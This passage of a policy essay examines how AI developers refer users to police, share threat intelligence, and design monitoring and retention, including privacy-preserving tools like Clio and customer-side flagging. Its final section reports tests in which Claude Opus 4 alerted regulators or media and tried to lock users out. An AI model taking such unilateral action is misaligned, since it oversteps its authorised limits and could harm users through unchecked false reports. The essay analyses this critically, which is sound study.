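These results could be different in an emergency, because police don't need a warrant when someone's life is in immediate danger. But the results in the table are still a practical reason for developers to have a person read a conversation before referring it, and to send only what that person has read.

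A legal duty to search could endanger prosecutions. Suppose Congress required chatbot companies to scan for murder plans, and a scan led police to a man with a gun and a map of his office. His lawyer would argue that the company had searched him on the government's orders, without a warrant or any reason to suspect him. If the judge agreed, prosecutors might be unable to use the conversation as evidence, and perhaps the gun and map too. Police could still have prevented the attack, but convicting him would be harder.

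The defence wouldn't always win. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. It treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had encouraged them and wanted the results, but it upheld the tests as a reasonable safety measure. A court might also find it reasonable to scan for planned massacres, though reading everyone's private conversations is a much wider search than testing railway workers.

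This is a strong reason for Congress to leave searching voluntary, as it did for child abuse material. Requiring a company to report a threat it already knows about carries less risk, because the company has finished its search by then.

Regular cooperation could create the same problem without a new law. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an airline employee opened a suspicious case and found drugs. The DEA had paid him for earlier tips and he expected another reward, so an appeals court treated him as a government agent. An AI developer has a better claim to independence than he did because it has its own reasons to look for dangerous users. That claim would weaken if an agency paid for referrals or supplied a list of things to look for.

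One existing classifier comes close to the line between a private search and a government search. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic can say that it runs the classifier to keep its own product safe, but a defendant could reply that the government helped design the search. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

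The doctrine matters less for threat sharing, since the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad and most foreign hackers will never be tried in the United States. It could matter for a criminal in Ohio who uses Claude Code to carry out ransomware attacks.

### AI developers and the US government

AI developers already have several kinds of ties to the US government. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before and after release. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, has sat on OpenAI's board since 2024.

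None of this proves that developers give users' conversations to the government. The testing agreements cover models, and the contracts cover how the Pentagon may use them. But the same company now sells to security agencies, submits its products to government testers and decides which users to report. AT&T had a similar mix of roles. In 1985, the year its partnership with the NSA began, it won a nearly $1 billion contract to supply the agency with computers.

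Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is the best recent evidence on whether an AI developer can refuse its government. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day, and soon added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

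Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The dispute resembles Qwest's in some ways. Both companies objected to surveillance of Americans and had government contracts to lose, and each had a competitor that was willing to agree. But the government pressed Qwest in secret, while Anthropic could argue its case in public and in court. The demands also differed, since the NSA wanted Qwest's customer records and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it used Claude. Anthropic's refusal therefore doesn't show how it would respond to a secret demand for users' conversations.

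Anthropic doesn't seem to have stopped sharing threat intelligence after it refused the Pentagon. Its September 2026 report covers cases from before, during and after the dispute, though it doesn't specify whether American agencies were among the authorities that received its findings. If they were, Anthropic supplied the government with intelligence in the same year as the refusal, which did the company considerable harm.

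### Which governments developers name and tell

Published threat reports mostly describe actors from countries that the United States regards as adversaries. All five groups in OpenAI's first report were tied to such countries. The user who wanted to discredit Japan's prime minister was also tied to one, China. Bloomberg Government quoted OpenAI as calling the wider Chinese effort to suppress dissent "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

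AI developers sometimes name people from friendly countries. OpenAI exposed an Israeli political marketing company in May 2024, and Anthropic linked an influence operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner. But neither developer appears to have publicly accused an American agency of misusing its models.

Several explanations fit this pattern. China and Russia may misuse these models more. American agencies can use them under contract, so the same activity might not break any rule. The developer may also see little of what happens on classified networks. Investigators may receive more leads about Russian hackers than about American ones, because their partners are mostly Western. Or a developer may find something embarrassing to Washington and not publish it. The published reports don't show which explanations are correct, because they contain only the cases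 the company chose to disclose.

Suppose an American sheriff's office used ChatGPT to draft fake comments against a local activist. OpenAI would have to decide whether to ban a police customer, whether to publish the case and whom to tell. Its published reports contain no rule for such cases. A developer could commit in advance to naming any government once its evidence reaches a stated level of confidence. It could also publish the number of state-linked cases it left out of its reports, without identifying them.

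Outsiders know even less about which governments receive the findings. Anthropic found a Russian spy targeting Ukrainian ministries and European embassies, but its statement about sharing with authorities is too general to show whether the Ukrainian government heard from the company directly, through the US government, or at all. The two referrals whose routes are best documented, from Florida and Brazil, both went to the FBI.

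American agencies are probably the main recipients of AI developers' threat intelligence. This is an inference from the fact that the leading developers have their headquarters, largest government contracts and closest legal obligations in the United States. If it is right, other countries depend on the US government to pass on warnings about attacks on their citizens and ministries, and the US government may have reasons to delay a warning when the attacker is one of its partners. Microsoft's European programme partly addresses this problem because Microsoft discloses which governments can receive intelligence directly.

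## How reporting duties shape the design of monitoring

An AI developer can lose some of its independence without any pressure from an agency if it gradually builds its monitoring around what the police need rather than what the developer needs to stop misuse.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he will burn down his neighbour's garage on Saturday, and asks which fuel to use. The developer can stop the misuse just by refusing to answer. It doesn't need to know who he is, and it could delete the conversation a minute later. But to help the police, it needs his name, his address, his earlier messages about the neighbour and some idea of whether he means it.

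### Six design choices

The table compares the two aims in their pure forms.

| Design choice | Built to stop misuse | Built to supply the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| What software scores | Whether an answer would help someone do harm | Whether the user is likely to act |
| How long records last | Seconds for one request, weeks for a campaign | Until investigators and courts have finished |
| Linking conversations and accounts | Enough to spot campaigns and banned users who return | As much as possible about one person |
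| Who reads conversations | Often nobody | Someone who can judge the danger and explain it later |
| Whether the company verifies identity | Mainly to let trusted users do risky work | Usually, because police need the right person |
| What counts as success | Harm blocked | Useful cases handed over |

Software that scored only whether the model gave dangerous help would count the 1,800 refusals that OpenAI reports in the Tumbler Ridge case as successes, while a police officer might read them as warnings.

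Anthropic's risk score for hackers, by contrast, includes how much Claude contributed to the harm. Guru and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim. The attacker still scores highly because Anthropic wants to catch such people early. That could justify sharing the malware's signature with other companies well before the police know of a victim.

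Storage periods reflect several aims. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat within 30 days after a consumer deletes it. If software flags a chat for breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. The company gives legal requirements, disputes and rule-breaking as reasons for keeping chats, and doesn't mention supplying the police. But if a classifier flagged a novelist's questions about poison in 2026, Anthropic could keep the score until 2033, five years after deleting the text that would clear her.

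Linking conversations helps with both aims. OpenAI points out that a message may seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across chats. Verifying identity can also help with both. Anthropic runs a verification programme so that security professionals can keep using Claude for work that resembles hacking. Verified names would also make referrals more accurate, for example when a teenager has used a parent's account.

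Companies can count referrals more easily than prevented harm, because nobody knows what a user would have done with an answer the model refused to give. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that OpenAI's October announcement gave a total for referrals but none for accounts banned or paused. If managers judged reviewers by the number of referrals, the reviewers would have a reason to refer doubtful cases.

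On most of these choices, OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems look as if they were built to stop misuse, with referrals added at the end for a few users. Threat sharing fits such a system more easily than referrals do, because Anthropic needs to know an attacker's servers, malware and methods to block the attacker, and other defenders want the same information.

### The exception for abuse images

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means that OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its staff won't see these customers' content even when software flags it. A footnote makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps so that staff can check and report them. The company cites the legal duty to report as the reason.

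This is the clearest documented case of a reporting duty changing what an AI developer keeps. The post describes no similar exception for murder plans, which US federal law doesn't require the company to report.

If Congress required reports of planned violence, OpenAI would probably need a second exception for text. It would be much wider than the first, because crime novels, song lyrics and angry messages about a boss can all resemble threats.

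Child protection also shows that one programme can pursue both aims. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced a new detection tool, messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people to help, and support for police investigators.

### Keeping too much and looking too little

A reporting duty can push a company to collect and keep more than it needs. If a reviewer clears a user who attacks someone months later, and the company has deleted the chat, it can't show a court why the reviewer thought the user was harmless. Its lawyers will want to keep every flagged chat, and perhaps unflagged ones too, in case an attack makes them relevant. Those records can then leak, and the company can be compelled to disclose them, including to lawyers in unrelated cases.

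A duty to report threats can also lead a company to monitor users less, because its staff can't be blamed for ignoring a threat they never read. The model might still refuse to help a user carry out a threat, but nobody would learn of his plan.

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has reduced its monitoring to avoid a reporting duty. OpenAI has monitored ordinary users more closely since Tumbler Ridge. Its zero-retention service prevents staff from seeing dangerous conversations, but OpenAI says the purpose is confidentiality, which its customers had asked for.

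A company could also store classifier scores for years as proof of diligence while its staff read very little. A law could discourage this by limiting how long companies keep flagged chats and requiring them to review the most serious flags promptly. But the more precisely a law specifies what companies must review, the more it resembles an order to search, which could make the companies agents of the state.

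### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Both companies have announced changes to their monitoring and safeguards and given reasons for them.

| Change | Main stated reason |
|---|---|
| OpenAI loosened its referral criteria and consulted outside experts | Reporting |
| OpenAI promised direct contacts for Canadian police | Reporting |
| OpenAI promised better detection of banned users who return | Safety |
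| OpenAI restricted answers about past attacks and weapons | Safety |
| OpenAI planned to end some chats and pause accounts | Safety |
| Anthropic updated its classifiers after studying banned accounts | Safety |
| Anthropic began keeping some business customers' data for 30 days | Safety |

In its February 2026 letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI presented the looser criteria and the police contacts as ways to improve reporting. O'Leary wrote that ministers had asked for the contacts, and that they would get information to Canadian police quickly. She gave a different reason for detecting banned users who return: to stop people from evading OpenAI's safeguards and to find the most dangerous of them first.

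The letter also promised periodic reviews of the thresholds at which software flags possible violence. These thresholds could matter more than the looser referral criteria, since reviewers can't refer an account they never see. O'Leary didn't commit OpenAI to lowering the thresholds, though after Tumbler Ridge the company seems more likely to lower them than raise them.

OpenAI's October 2026 measures mostly concern what ChatGPT tells people. ChatGPT will describe past massacres and their perpetrators in less detail, even when other websites have the information. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so even historians will get restricted answers. Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information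 that could be misused.

OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence or seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, the company may pause the account. OpenAI says it wants to intervene earlier and is working with mental health and violence prevention experts.

Ending the chat could stop a conversation that is making someone angrier, but it could also cut off a person who was about to calm down or name a target. It isn't clear whether a person will review each chat that ChatGPT ends. The feature could lead to more referrals if someone does, but otherwise it could become a way for OpenAI to deal with dangerous users without learning much about them.

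After studying 832 accounts it had banned for hacking, Anthropic expanded its classifiers and its probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity, to catch the methods most common among high-risk attackers. On its most capable models, it also introduced software that blocks requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive. Guru and colleagues present these changes as ways to detect and stop misuse. They separately mention that Anthropic was already sharing findings with government and industry.

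Developers can also use flags to improve the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how the team that detects harmful answers works with the people who train Claude. If a classifier keeps flagging the same bad answer from Claude, training the next version to refuse does more good than reporting each person who asked.

Neither company gave liability as a reason, but companies facing lawsuits rarely would. OpenAI sent its letter 16 days after the Tumbler Ridge attack and announced the October measures less than six weeks after British Columbia sued. The timing fits both fear of liability and a sincere attempt to prevent another attack. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, so OpenAI could make these changes without conceding its case.

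### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Developers can learn a lot about misuse without having staff read individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how Anthropic does this:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
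4. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.

An analyst using Clio might learn that many accounts are producing articles to attract search traffic, without seeing any of the articles. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

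Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam, and banned them. To ban them, it had to trace the pattern back to the accounts, so a finding from Clio can lead to an investigation that uses individual records.

Clio suits threat sharing much better than referrals. If 300 accounts ask for similar fake reviews, Clio groups them together and an analyst can investigate the group. But when one man describes a plan to kill his brother, Clio either discards the conversation because no others resemble it or puts it in a larger group about family arguments.

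Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's privacy rests on tests and not on a formal guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information might be extracted from this kind of summary. Google researchers have built an alternative with a mathematical guarantee, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, based on differential privacy. In its simplest form, differential privacy requires that for any possible result

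P(result with your conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose ε is 0.1, and a report would have a 10% chance of mentioning plans to kill a relative if the man had never used the chatbot. With his conversation included, the chance could rise to about 11% at most. Nobody reading the report could tell whether he was there.

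The guarantee therefore protects him by making him impossible to find, and no improvement in the software can change that. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applied Urania to people's requests for AI-generated images. This is a better use for it, because Google wanted to know what people in general were asking for, and its researchers couldn't look at individual images or conversations.

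### Leaving the records with business customers

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its most capable models be stored for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some misuse, such as a state's espionage campaign, becomes visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

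Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the rule led companies including Microsoft to restrict their staff's use of the models. OpenAI saw an opportunity and on 19 August previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule.

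With Private Safety Processing, software looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys. If it finds something, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more.

Anthropic announced a similar system about two weeks later. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that flags will go directly to the customer's staff, and that Anthropic employees will not be required to review them. The company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Willing's headline is overstated, though, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that 30-day retention was still the default in November and that zero retention was a temporary option for eligible customers.

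A developer that uses these systems gives up most referrals. If a bank employee tells Claude that he will shoot his manager, the bank receives the flag and has to decide whether to call the police. A developer that knows only that the flag was severe and concerned violence has very little to report.

Monitoring that sends flags only to the customer may weaken threat sharing. If a hacker steals passwords from three companies, each company sees its own flags, but connecting them requires someone who can see all three sets. A customer that is running a fraud would also receive the warning about it. Anthropic limits this risk by choosing which customers are eligible and continuing to run its real-time classifiers on everyone's requests.

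These designs exist mainly because large customers wanted privacy and could take their business elsewhere. Reporting duties had little influence. Consumers are more likely to confide a violent thought to a chatbot, but they have no comparable bargaining power, and Anthropic still keeps their chats on its own systems.

### Telling a parent or a friend

A developer can also alert someone other than the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how an adult user can choose another adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.

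This avoids many of the objections to a referral, because the user has agreed to it, knows who will be told and gets a chance to speak first. But it works only for people who have someone to choose and have set it up. It also covers only self-harm, so it wouldn't warn anyone about the man who wants to burn down the garage.

Parents can link their OpenAI accounts to a teenager's. OpenAI may then alert them to acute distress, and since July 2026 it also notifies them if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. It is working on alerts for paused accounts. A parent can take away a weapon or arrange counselling without creating a police record. However, a parent may be the person in danger, as the shooter's mother was in Tumbler Ridge.

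The alerts to parents don't seem reliable yet. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen linked teen accounts, and no alert arrived. The test can't show how often alerts fail for real families, but parents who rely on them may watch their children less closely.

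### Separating blocking from referrals

At OpenAI, the first human review covers both whether a user has broken the rules and whether the user may carry out an attack. A company could instead split these questions between two teams. The first would block misuse, ban accounts, and pass to the second only cases that seemed to meet the published referral threshold. The second would decide whether to call the police and would not be responsible for bans.

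Having separate teams for blocking and referrals would make it harder for the police to influence what the company blocks or scans for. An agent on friendly terms with the referral team couldn't ask it to adjust a classifier. The company could also judge the blocking team by harm prevented and the referral team by how many of its cases proved serious.

Separating blocking from referral causes delay and loses context. A second reader has to start again, perhaps hours before an attack, and may not know what the first reader noticed about the user's earlier accounts. The blocking team would still have to spot cases that might need referral, so the separation could never be complete.

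No major AI developer appears to have said publicly that it separates the two jobs this way. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* points out that Anthropic's policies don't explain who decides on a referral, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that reviewers don't refer.

### Reports by the model itself

So far, a person at the company has decided whether to refer a user. A model working as an agent could, in principle, contact the authorities itself, since it may have access to email.

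In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that, in tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted on its own against users engaged in serious wrongdoing. The tests were unusual in that Anthropic had given Claude command-line tools, evidence of the wrongdoing and instructions to act boldly. The virtual reality brand VIVE gave the example on its blog of a user asking for help falsifying drug research data. Claude might respond by alerting regulators or the media, or by trying to lock the user out of the computer system. Many people were alarmed because they thought Claude might report them during ordinary use. The finding shows what the model could do under the test conditions and is not evidence that it was reporting customers.

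There is a reasonable case for letting a model report. An agent working through a company's files may find proof of a dangerous fraud that no employee dares to reveal. It can also act immediately, and in a zero-retention service the developer's staff may never see the evidence.

The case against letting a model send reports itself is stronger for now. A model can't easily check whether the files it finds are genuine, part of a training exercise or planted to frame a colleague. Copies of one model share the same faults, so a mistake that a human employee would make once could produce thousands of false reports in a week. And if the model sends the email itself, no one can review it first and stop it.

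In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's policy, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that Claude could in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. But they don't think its judgement is good enough yet, and they want it to rule out unauthorised reports for now. Claude may object, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has given it.

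A hospital could therefore let Claude report suspected data fraud to the hospital's compliance office, where a person would check the evidence before anyone called a regulator. The policy doesn't restrict Anthropic's staff, who can still report a user whom Claude will never report. In the Florida case, separate software flagged the woman's messages and people decided to report her.
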